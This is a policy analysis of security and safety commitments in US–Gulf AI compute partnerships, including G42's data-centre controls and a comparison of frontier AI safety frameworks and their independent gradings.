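| OpenAI–G42, Stargate UAE (May 2025) | No | Silent; secure access is an aim | Silent; responsible access is an aim | Silent; "safe" AI is OpenAI's general aim | Silent; "close coordination" with the US government | Silent |
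| Microsoft–Humain (August 2026) | No | Silent; meeting customers' requirements is an aim | Silent; "responsible AI adoption" is an aim | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Cohere–Humain (2026) | No | Silent; "secure" AI is an aim | Silent; "trusted" AI is an aim | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The comparison is a little unfair to the later deals, because Microsoft and G42 revealed the IGAA's terms over eighteen months, whereas most of the other rows cover one or two press releases. Still, Microsoft disclosed in its first announcement, in April 2024, that a binding security agreement existed, and none of the later partners disclosed one.

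Nearly all of the later partnerships promise security, but they rarely explain who is supposed to be kept out. Amazon said that the Riyadh machines would have the security that customers need "to run AI workloads with confidence". A bank would read this as protection for its data against thieves. That protection would not address Washington's worry about who the customers are, since a data centre could protect its tenants' data well and still rent chips to a front company for the Chinese military.

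Responsible AI comes up less often and commits the companies to even less. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* uses the phrase to describe Bedrock, a service that gives Amazon's customers models from several developers. Amazon was advertising a feature, and Humain accepted no duty. OpenAI wrote that Stargate helps American allies get access to AI "responsibly and securely", but it is hard to think of anything G42 could do that would clearly break that promise.

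The partners say almost nothing about severe risks from the models themselves. OpenAI came closest when it described Stargate as serving "safe, secure, and broadly beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). But OpenAI has that aim for everything it does, and G42 did not accept any test or limit by helping to build the cluster. The omission is more surprising in xAI's partnership with Humain, because the two companies intend to train frontier models in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok nationwide.

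The promises that could be checked disappeared after 2024. No later announcement in the table contains a know-your-customer rule, a ban on training by Chinese firms, an assurance to either government or a committee that meets on fixed dates. OpenAI did say that it had developed Stargate UAE in close coordination with the US government, which could mean that officials had set detailed conditions or only that they had approved of the project.

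The promises are vague, and Humain's press releases often end with a warning that actual results may differ and that the company has no obligation to update its statements. AMD tells investors that its business could suffer from export rules, problems in controlling "gray market" sales of its products, and issues over the responsible use of AI. Its executives left these risks out of their remarks about Humain. The warnings cover AMD's whole business, so they are not evidence of a problem in Saudi Arabia. But AMD evidently regards diversion as a real possibility, and it has not announced what Humain must do to prevent it.

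### What one published contract contains

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, though they may black out parts. Some of G42's contracts with Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, are therefore public, and readers can use them to check how much an announcement leaves out.

Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023) is a contract with G42's American holding company, signed seven months before Microsoft announced the IGAA. It has a clause headed "Records and Audits" and a definition of a "Sanctioned Person". The definition covers anyone on the main American, European and British sanctions lists, anyone with whom a government restricts or forbids business, and people and companies based in embargoed places such as Iran and North Korea. China is not among the embargoed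 places, so a Chinese company that is not on a sanctions list usually falls outside the definition, as it does under G42's own screening policy.

The two companies signed an order for computers on the same day. Cerebras' *Purchase Order* (2023) lists liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance for a breach, as "Not Applicable". In a supply contract such damages usually compensate the buyer for late delivery, so outsiders can learn little from the entry about what would follow a security breach. Cerebras blacked out the price, the number of machines, the delivery address and the cap on liability, so the filing does not show where the computers went or how much money was at stake in a dispute.

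The companies kept using the 2023 agreement after the IGAA. Cerebras' *Statement of Work* (2024) is a July 2024 order for further services under it. When Cerebras prepared to go public in 2026, it also filed a 33-page framework agreement with G42 on the supply of goods, listed in BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026). So G42 was buying from an American chip company under separate contracts, outside the IGAA's customer rules as Microsoft described them.

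Given the Cerebras contracts, it is risky to assume that Humain's contracts have no such terms just because no one has mentioned them publicly. Commercial agreements routinely include audit and sanctions clauses that rarely appear in press releases, so Humain's contracts with American suppliers probably contain something similar. But these routine clauses mostly require each party to obey laws that already apply to it. They would not give Humain a responsible-AI policy or a committee that reviews its customers. A Humain contract could become public in the same way as the Cerebras contracts if one of its American partners considered it important enough to file.

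### Owners, suppliers and tenants

An American company's role in a cluster determines what it can usefully promise about it. If the company owns and runs the machines, it can see which accounts are using them and close an account. If it only sold the chips, it usually can't see who uses them. If it rents space, it controls its own work but has no say over other customers at the site.

Microsoft's position is strongest in its own UAE data centres, where it can check customers itself rather than rely on G42's assurances. Amazon will be in a similar position in the ordinary cloud region it is building in Saudi Arabia for $5.3 billion, separately from the AI Zone. A company that runs its own data centres owes its security duties mainly to its customers and, as the exporter, to the US government. It needs few promises from a Gulf partner unless the partner provides the building, the staff or the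 customers.

The AI Zone mixes the roles. Amazon (2025) named Humain as an example customer for its "AI Factories", in which Amazon installs its own equipment in someone else's data centre. Humain would then control entry to the building and the power supply, while Amazon managed the machines, perhaps jointly with Humain. Humain will also join Amazon's reseller programme. If a company in Jakarta bought computing time through Humain, Humain might know the buyer while Amazon saw only an account number. The two companies would have to agree on who checks the buyer's ownership and who cuts it off if the check finds a problem, but they have not said how they divide that work.

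Legal ownership matters less than control of the machines. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so they would be the ones to notice unusual use. Cisco is contributing "zero-trust" security, which requires users and devices to keep proving who they are, even from inside the building. This helps an operator enforce its rules, but someone still has to decide who is allowed in. At the planned xAI sites, the partners will operate the data centres together, so it is unclear which of them would make that decision.

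Suppliers have much less control over how their chips are used. According to TelecomTV, Humain has opened its own AI cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips and already serves government departments and businesses. Once the chips are in Riyadh, Nvidia can refuse to deliver more or stop supporting the ones it has sold, but it does not normally see who rents them. A supplier that wants to know has to write reporting duties into the sales contract, then trust the reports or pay for inspections. It also has a commercial reason not to check too closely, since a strict seller may lose the next order to a rival. Humain already buys from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which makes it harder for any one of them to enforce strict terms.

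As investors, AMD and Cisco could have more influence over the joint venture than an ordinary supplier would. Shareholders can often demand information, and partners with large enough stakes can block decisions. The companies have not disclosed whether AMD and Cisco have such rights over the choice of customers. In August 2026 they advertised a platform that, according to AMD, will give customers greater control over where they keep their data and how their AI systems are "deployed and governed". This is close to the opposite of the IGAA. A ministry anxious about foreign interference would welcome that control, but it could make it harder for an American partner to find out what a customer is doing.

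A developer that rents machines from Humain has a different worry, because it wants protection from Humain itself. It is likely to ask for locked data halls, limits on which Humain staff may enter, and a promise that nobody will copy its model weights. Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generating models, contracted for all 100 megawatts of the joint venture's first data centre, according to Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025). As the only customer there, Luma would in effect decide what the machines were used for, and Humain's customer checks would consist of checking Luma.

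In this kind of tenancy, the tenant's own safety policy matters more than anything Humain has promised, and outsiders can look up that policy only if they know who the tenant is. Humain's October 2026 expansion with Nvidia includes 50 megawatts for an American customer that the companies have not named, The National reported. Cohere has been named, but it is Canadian, so the US government would have leverage over its work in Saudi Arabia mainly through the American chips it uses.

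### Microsoft with G42 and Microsoft with Humain

Microsoft has made both kinds of agreement, so its conduct gives some idea of why the promises became vaguer. In August 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced a "long-term strategic collaboration" with Microsoft that starts with two projects. The companies intend to offer ALLaM, Humain's family of Arabic-language models, through Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, and in its Copilot assistant. Humain's experts will also join Microsoft engineers who work inside customers' organisations to help them use AI.

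Microsoft brought G42 money, cloud services and the use of restricted chips, whereas the Humain deal puts a Saudi model on an American platform. The companies announced no investment in Humain, no seat on its board and no shipment of chips. The Humain announcement is also more tentative, with much about what the companies "intend" to do and what customers "could" build. An assurance would therefore have less to protect in the Humain deal, at least for now.

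Suppose a trading company in Riyadh is secretly working for a Chinese firm that wants to train a model. If it went to G42 for Microsoft's technology, the IGAA as Microsoft described it would oblige G42 to find out who was behind the request and to refuse it. If it tried to build something with ALLaM on Foundry, it would be using Microsoft's platform, and Microsoft could presumably close the account under its ordinary customer terms, without any promise from Humain. But if the trading company rented Nvidia chips from Humain's cloud, nothing in the announced collaboration would let Microsoft intervene. Only Humain's checks, its contract with a supplier or the conditions of an American export licence could stop the deal.

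So the missing terms matter little while the collaboration is about ALLaM and visiting engineers. They would matter much more if Microsoft began to supply Humain with computing power, and the companies say they want to explore infrastructure, among other areas. Microsoft has since announced its technology framework for four Gulf countries, including Saudi Arabia, and that framework might supply some of the missing terms.

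The two agreements also differ on responsible AI. G42 said it was adopting Microsoft's policies, including the rules on red-teaming. Humain and Microsoft said only that they would explore how their technologies "can support responsible AI adoption" in the region. Microsoft may require Humain to test ALLaM before offering it on Foundry, but it has not announced such a condition. Brad Smith's remarks changed too. In 2024 he described duties G42 owed to Microsoft and assurances both firms gave to governments. In 2026 he spoke of meeting "the security and governance requirements of enterprise and public sector customers", which are standards buyers set for products.

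The limited scope of the Humain deal does not fully explain the pattern, because Amazon's announcements omit the same terms even though its project involves up to 150,000 chips. Bargaining power is probably part of the explanation, since a firm with its own chip supply has little reason to let a software partner audit it. G42 depended on Microsoft for advanced chips in 2024, whereas Humain could choose among several American suppliers almost from the start. SceneNow reported that in November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

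Washington's role had changed as well. In 2024 Microsoft had to win over sceptical officials and legislators. The 2025 deals came out around a presidential visit and a US–Saudi investment forum, and the White House openly supported them. The companies had less need to reassure the public, and the US government could write its demands directly into export licences. If it did, many of the missing duties still exist, but the companies now owe them to the Commerce Department. We can't tell from the announcements alone whether this happened or the partners simply agreed to less.

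### Humain's position on Chinese equipment and users

G42 said publicly that it could not work with both sides, and then sold its Chinese holdings. In the announcements in the table, Humain gave no similar assurance, such as a promise to avoid Chinese equipment or turn away Chinese customers. It may have made such promises in interviews or in private talks with American officials, as G42 did in 2023. As a new company, Humain also had no long record of Chinese partnerships to undo.

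AMD and Cisco are the exclusive technology partners of their joint venture with Humain, which presumably leaves little room there for Huawei's rival chips and network gear. This commercial term may partly substitute for an obligation between governments on equipment. The companies would have wanted exclusivity for their own profit whatever Washington thought. It does not cover Humain's other data centres, and the three partners could change it if their interests changed.

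Humain has mostly stressed how open its service is to users. The systems with AMD chips serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", and Amazon expects to bring in customers from around the world. Promoting the AMD deal, Amin called it an "open invitation to the world's innovators" and said that only imagination would limit access to advanced AI. But Humain is still subject to American export law, which bars some of those innovators from using the chips, so it will have to turn certain customers away. In these announcements, Humain did not explain how it would identify them.

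## How the security terms work inside a data centre

G42 has disclosed more than Humain about how it keeps barred users away from American chips. Its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, personnel and computer controls, is probably the clearest public example of how a Gulf company carries out its security promises in a data centre.

A contract can bar certain users from accessing the chips, but the operator has to turn that ban into specific rules to enforce it. A manager must approve each account, locks or software must block everyone else, and a log must record each access attempt so that someone can check for mistakes later.

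### The layers of the RTE

G42 says the RTE's controls follow the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards for federal agencies. The catalogue's entries are quite general. In Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, an unofficial copy, the entry on account management requires an organisation to appoint account managers and have every new account approved. Other entries cover enforcing those approvals and controlling where information may flow. Another unofficial copy, grokify's *PE*, lists 25 physical and environmental protection controls for the most sensitive systems.

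The catalogue leaves many details to the organisation, including which staff must receive the physical security policy. Two data centres can therefore both follow the catalogue but differ a lot in strictness. G42's claim to follow the principles is also weaker than a certificate from an assessor who has checked each control.

G42 keeps its data centres locked and fits them only with Western hardware, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). "Western" presumably refers to the suppliers, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. People familiar with the matter also told Semafor that G42 had stripped its older sites of parts with ties to China. The servers are physically separate from the security cameras and the cooling system. Cameras often have weak software, and without this separation an attacker who took one over could use it to reach the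 servers. The computing systems use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, which protects data from theft but does not prevent misuse of the systems by a customer whom G42 has approved by mistake.

G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. A nationality rule is easy to apply at hiring, but it would miss an employee with another passport who took money from Chinese intelligence. To guard against that, G42 would have to limit what each employee can access and watch for odd behaviour. Its published list of controls includes strict authorisation, continuous logging and the separation of regulated systems. Semafor also described extensive telemetry, or automatic measurement of what the machines are doing. G42 might infer from a jump in computing use that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security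 concerns.

The RTE seems to have grown out of the Microsoft deal. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, said in July 2026 that the IGAA had led to the RTE's design, with heavy input from Microsoft and the US government (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). If so, the contract led to working security controls as well as written assurances.

Core42's general counsel had earlier stressed a different purpose for the RTE. In The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025), she called it a "sovereign wrapper" that lets government clients use Microsoft's cloud while meeting their own rules on where data stays. The same controls can serve both purposes, but the purposes conflict if an American official wants to know what one of those governments is doing on the machines.

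After a meeting with Emirati officials in March 2026, the US State Department described the RTE as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 (2025) had earlier called it "approved" under Commerce Department guidelines but did not say who approved it. These statements are good evidence that the RTE exists and that the US government takes it seriously.

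There is much less evidence of how well it works. G42 hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its data centres and find weaknesses, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*. That is a more demanding test than a review of policies, but G42 commissioned it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) presents the RTE as proof that strict controls and fast deployment can go together. The paper discloses that its authors helped to design and build the RTE while at another firm. It also recommends a larger role for outside security consultants, a service its authors sell. *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*, from the small trade site BTW Media, found no independent, standardised results in the public record.

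Humain or another newcomer could copy the approach, but not quickly. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach verified production, for less than a tenth of its total spending. The main shortage is people who understand all of export law, AI security and cloud engineering.

### The assurance framework of 2026

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add an "Assurance Compute Framework" to the RTE. The framework would introduce location checks on chips, a shared record of how G42 uses them, and cryptographic tracking of the computing itself.

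G42's announcement doesn't name a method for checking a chip's location. Engineers have proposed timing the chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine can't answer in its place. Timing replies to a server in Abu Dhabi could show that a chip was not in Shenzhen, but might not show whether it was in Abu Dhabi or Dubai.

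The shared record is the "common operating picture", a military term for a display that gives everyone the same view of a situation. G42 wants it to show continuously where each American chip is, who controls it and what use G42 has authorised. For example, an official might see that a batch of chips in a certain hall was serving an approved hospital. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He did not explain whether officials would see the raw data or a summary prepared by G42, which would be much less useful to them.

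The cryptographic tracking would record computing use down to the token, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model takes in or produces. G42 has published few technical details, but such systems usually attach a digital signature to each record. If an employee later deleted the records of a customer's night-time jobs, the remaining records would no longer be consistent with each other. The signatures would not verify the customer's identity, however, so even a complete record of an account's activity would be little help if the account belonged to a front company.

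Official accounts disagree about how far the common operating picture has progressed. The State Department's statement after the March meeting said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. By 1 July the UAE's commercial attaché was writing in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) that it already "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which covers events up to July 2026, says that G42 "is piloting" the system, but describes the tracking of every token as if it were already happening. A limited trial would fit most of these statements.

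| Control | Status by mid-2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Locked sites, screening, separation and logging | Operating | G42, Semafor and, for the RTE as a whole, the State Department |
| Telemetry that could reveal very large training runs | Operating | Semafor |
| Location checks on chips | Intended in February 2026 | G42 |
| Common operating picture | In a pilot | UAE Embassy |
| Cryptographic tracking of tokens | Intended in February 2026, later described as part of the pilot | G42, UAE Embassy |

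Helberg called the framework voluntary, so G42 could presumably slow it down or drop it. The July 2026 rule that gave G42 licence-free chips does not mention the RTE or location checks. Al Kaissi said afterwards that G42 would not relax its security. G42 has good reason to keep that promise, because it may need the Commerce Department to renew its access in April 2027.

### A chip that someone tries to move abroad

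Suppose a technician in Abu Dhabi agrees to sell servers to a broker, who will ship them to China. The technician has to enter the hall, which leaves an entry record and perhaps video. When he unplugs a server, it stops sending telemetry. If G42 follows the practice that Alvarez & Marsal recommends, it also has a list of serial numbers to check against the machines in the racks, and the next count will show that servers are missing. With working location checks, the missing chips would either not respond or respond from too far away.

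At roughly three kilowatts per chip, the theft of a thousand chips would cut the site's power use by about three megawatts, which somebody would surely notice, but the theft of eight would look like one server down for repair. A chip that is switched off can't respond to a location check, so somebody has to go and look to find out whether it was stolen or is just broken.

G42's own staff would see nearly all of this evidence first. The manufacturer knows which serial numbers it shipped but usually doesn't know which rack they are in. The US Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities on sensitive trade, according to the Federal Register, but the July rule doesn't give that officer access to G42's logs. Until the common operating picture works, American officials would probably depend on G42 to report the loss. The scheme could go unnoticed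 for a long time if the technician's accomplice was the person who counted the servers or signed off broken ones as scrap.

Smugglers can also avoid the data centre. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged people linked to a large server maker with sending about $2.5 billion of AI hardware to China. According to Alvarez & Marsal's summary of the allegations, the servers went from the United States to Southeast Asia, where intermediaries repackaged them for Chinese buyers. The RTE could not have caught this, because it protects only the chips that reach G42. The firm also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. The estimate covers every route and is not specific to G42, but it shows that buyers will go to great trouble to get these chips.

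War could make missing chips easier to explain away. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that Iranian drones and missiles made it difficult and dangerous to build data centres in the Gulf in 2026. A strike on a working data centre would test the controls on its chips, because guards might leave, cameras might lose power, and staff might move servers in a hurry. G42 would then have to account for each chip by serial number, and a thief could claim that the missing ones had burned. The security terms that Microsoft and G42 have described do not cover such an emergency, though the contract itself may.

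### A barred user behind a shell company

A barred user can rent computing power without moving a chip. Suppose a supplier to China's military pays a lawyer in Cyprus to set up a film-effects studio, with a local man as its owner on paper. The studio has a believable reason to rent GPUs, and it buys time on Core42's machines through a reseller.

A new film studio could, for example, rent chips on behalf of a hidden user. The know-your-customer (KYC) check starts with documents such as a company registration, the owner's passport and a bank account. Staff compare the names with US blacklists and find no match, because the studio is new and its nominal owner has a clean record. A better check would cover where the studio's money came from and whether it had ever worked on a film. Once the studio starts work, the machines record when it logs in, from which internet address, how many chips it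 uses and how much data it downloads. A login from Shenzhen would be suspicious, but the real user could easily route the connection through Cyprus.

Core42 sells through resellers in several countries and also offers an on-demand service, The Circuit reported in 2025. A reseller may know the buyer while Core42 sees only the account, as in Humain's planned resale of Amazon's services. Core42's executives promised customers "quick, seamless access" without skipping compliance, but carefully checking who really owns a company takes time. Core42 has not published its instructions to resellers, so outsiders can't tell whether it repeats their checks.

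Another problem is what Alvarez & Marsal calls "vicarious use", in which an approved customer serves customers of its own. If the studio sold access to an image generator, Core42 would see one account, however many people used the generator. Alvarez & Marsal admits that an operator can hardly observe this in real time.

The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs a supercomputer under a stricter system. Its licence to use American chips requires it to screen the chips' end users, and a committee that has reviewed research proposals since 2009 now helps with those controls. Alvarez & Marsal itself oversees the arrangement as a security consultant approved by the Commerce Department. The film studio would find it much harder to get past a committee that asked about each project. But a university mostly deals with researchers it can identify, while a commercial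 cloud has to serve many strangers. The consultants describe G42's approach as more automated.

Telemetry might still expose the studio if it tried to train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from late 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. On 2,000 chips, that would take about 58 days of almost nonstop work, which would be unusual for a film studio. The studio could spread the job over several accounts, but chips training the same model must exchange data constantly, so Core42 might notice the traffic between them. If the studio only ran a finished model, its usage would look much like any other customer's.

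A May 2026 US guidance note confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the recipient is in the UAE, Mondaq reported. US officials had worried that a gap in the rules let Chinese firms buy such chips, according to The Next Web. The licence requirement applies to shipments, though, and the studio receives no chips. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would treat remote use more like an export.

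American companies also struggle to identify their users. In June 2026 an export control order required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day. Core42 would face a similar problem if Washington demanded the nationality of each person behind its accounts.

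### Why the records do not show what a model can do

Even if every control worked, G42 would mainly know where its chips were, who rented them and how heavily they were used. From this it could estimate the most computing a customer could have used to train a model, but it would not know what the customer had trained the model to do.

Two biotechnology firms that have passed every check could each rent 500 chips for a month and have identical bills and usage graphs, even if one trained a model to design enzymes for washing powder and the other trained a model that turned out to be good at designing toxins. A customer could also bring a model that someone else had trained and adjust it with a few chips in an afternoon. The telemetry would then show a small job, even if the finished model was very capable.

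An operator could learn more about how the machines are used by reading what goes into and comes out of them. But customers such as banks and hospitals would object, and data protection laws may forbid it. For this reason, Alvarez & Marsal calls checking end use "only partially solved". The operator can instead guess the type of work from patterns such as memory use and network traffic, but this reveals less.

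Confidential computing keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it. The hardware can prove that it is running a certain program without showing the data to the data centre's staff. This helps protect a customer's secrets and might stop a technician from copying model weights, but it also leaves the operator with less to examine when it suspects misuse.

G42's promises to other governments limit what it can show Washington. Under its "Digital Embassies" plan, a foreign government can use G42's data centres and keep full legal authority over its data and systems, according to Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI*. G42 could still tell American officials which government was using which chips, but it could hardly let them read that government's files. Helberg's "total transparency" therefore probably can't extend to the content of the work.

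The operator also can no longer monitor a model once a customer copies its weights to another data centre. Alvarez & Marsal considers protecting weights an unsolved problem, partly because a rival can imitate a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, without stealing the weights. AI agents can also pass work on to other programs and agents, and the logs may then no longer show who asked for what.

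Finding out whether a model could help someone make a toxin requires testing the model itself, with questions chosen by people who know the subject. G42's announcement of the assurance framework does not include such a test.

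## Whether the terms reach catastrophic risk

Developers describe their tests for dangerous abilities separately, in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. G42 and Microsoft each have a framework, but neither has announced that the IGAA covers its framework.

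The frameworks began as a public pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Microsoft and G42, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments supported the commitments, but a company that breaks them risks only its reputation.

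### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, with help from METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that could do much more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

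G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". The trade magazine Intelligent CIO Middle East reported that the thresholds already covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but METR lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as covered.

G42 first tests a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If the model does worse than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. Otherwise, G42 runs deeper tests, using careful prompts, extra training and software tools to get the model's best performance. It may test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.

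The presumption saves work for a company whose models are weaker than the leading ones, but it relies on someone else having tested the stronger model well. It could also miss the risk from a specialised model that is weak in general but strong in one branch of biology. G42 acknowledges that researchers know less about testing biological design tools and promises to develop measures for them "over time".

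The test results determine which safeguards G42 must apply:

| Level | Safeguards against misuse of a released model | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new for catastrophic risks | Nothing new for catastrophic risks; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user should not reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored hackers should be highly unlikely |
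| 3 | Should withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse | Should withstand concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Should withstand concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Should withstand concerted attempts with state support |

The two highest security levels have almost the same goal, so it is hard to tell from the goals alone what G42 would add at level 4. G42 will also wait until a model reaches a threshold before updating the framework with a more advanced threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, such as those at level 3.

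The framework has a clear stopping rule. If G42 can't provide the required safeguards against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't provide the required security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The word "restrict" would allow G42 to keep selling the model to fewer customers.

A governance board oversees all this. G42 named its members as the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They investigate possible breaches and refer serious ones to G42's Executive Leadership Committee. All four work for G42, so the main outside check is an annual external review. G42's announcement said the reviews would "ensure compliance", but the framework, as quoted by METR, says they are to ensure its "adequacy". A reviewer who checked only adequacy could approve the framework even if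 G42 was not following it.

G42 also promised annual transparency reports, and the first review and report should have been due by about February 2026. G42 promises the reports on its web page about the framework but doesn't mention a finished report or review there. It may have published them elsewhere. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether any G42 model has come close to a threshold.

### Microsoft's framework

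Microsoft's revised policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each of the first three. It has not set thresholds for the last two and is still researching how to test for them.

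Microsoft's biological threshold is probably lower than G42's. Suppose a model could give real help with a known pathogen to someone with a biology degree, but not to a beginner. Microsoft would rate it high and would have to review it further and add safeguards before release. The same model might stay below G42's threshold.

After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again and repeats this process until the risk is low or medium. If it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it pauses development and deployment. Executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision to release a model.

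The framework covers Microsoft's own frontier models and any other developer's model that Microsoft retrains using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Assuming a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, not far below what DeepSeek reported for training V3. Adapting a finished model for a ministry would normally take much less, so Microsoft would apply its broader responsible-AI programme but not this framework.

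Microsoft attributes the 2026 revision of its policy on severe risks to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in New York and California. The revision added loss of control and manipulation, which the EU code treats as systemic risks. So governments have already changed the policy, but no one has publicly credited a Gulf contract with such a change.

Microsoft's annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses in the year to June 2026. This is some evidence that the company's general review process is active, but the figure does not show how any model scored on biological or cyber risk.

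### Humain's position

Humain was not among the twelve companies with frameworks that METR listed in December 2025, though it may have published one since. None of its main partnership announcements mentions one. The company did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit. Its role may also partly explain its absence from the list, since most frameworks are written for developers and the OECD's policy database describes Humain as Saudi Arabia's flagship platform for AI infrastructure. But Humain also develops the ALLaM models, so it will eventually need a policy on what they can do.

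Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published a general policy, the National AI Risk Management Framework, for government and private organisations in every sector, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework*. It gives them a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. An earlier draft outlined compliance requirements for developers, according to the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a US government notice to exporters. Humain could use this method to test ALLaM for dangerous knowledge, but doing so would not be a public promise about which test result would stop a release.

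For now, the published policies on severe risks at Humain's sites come mostly from its partners and tenants, and they vary a lot. xAI plans to train frontier models in Saudi Arabia. As of December 2025, xAI's policy set conditions for releasing a model, but METR did not list the company among the eight with conditions for halting development. Cohere will use Humain's computing power for its next models. METR found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in Cohere's framework, which mostly covers customers' more ordinary risks.

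### What independent graders found

SaferAI produced the most detailed grading of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

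The table shows the companies with a role in the Gulf deals. "Treatment" covers safeguards, and "governance" covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |
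| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |

G42 came third overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and second on governance, though few people would call it a leading model developer. However, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and a company advised by a grader is more likely to include what the grader looks for. Microsoft might score higher now, because its score predates the 2026 revision of its framework, which describes risk modelling and open-ended searches for new risks.

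The scores measure what companies have written down. A company can score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the usual account of its tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%.

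The researchers also named six companies that had joined the Seoul commitments but not published a framework. One was the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre that builds its own models. The Seoul pledge therefore did not get every UAE signatory to publish even a framework.

A second grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers much more than the frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. A panel of experts graded nine companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Grades for safety frameworks ran from B- to F, with a median of D. Six of the nine companies failed on "existential safety", which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic had the highest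 overall score, 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and three companies failed overall, including xAI and Mistral.

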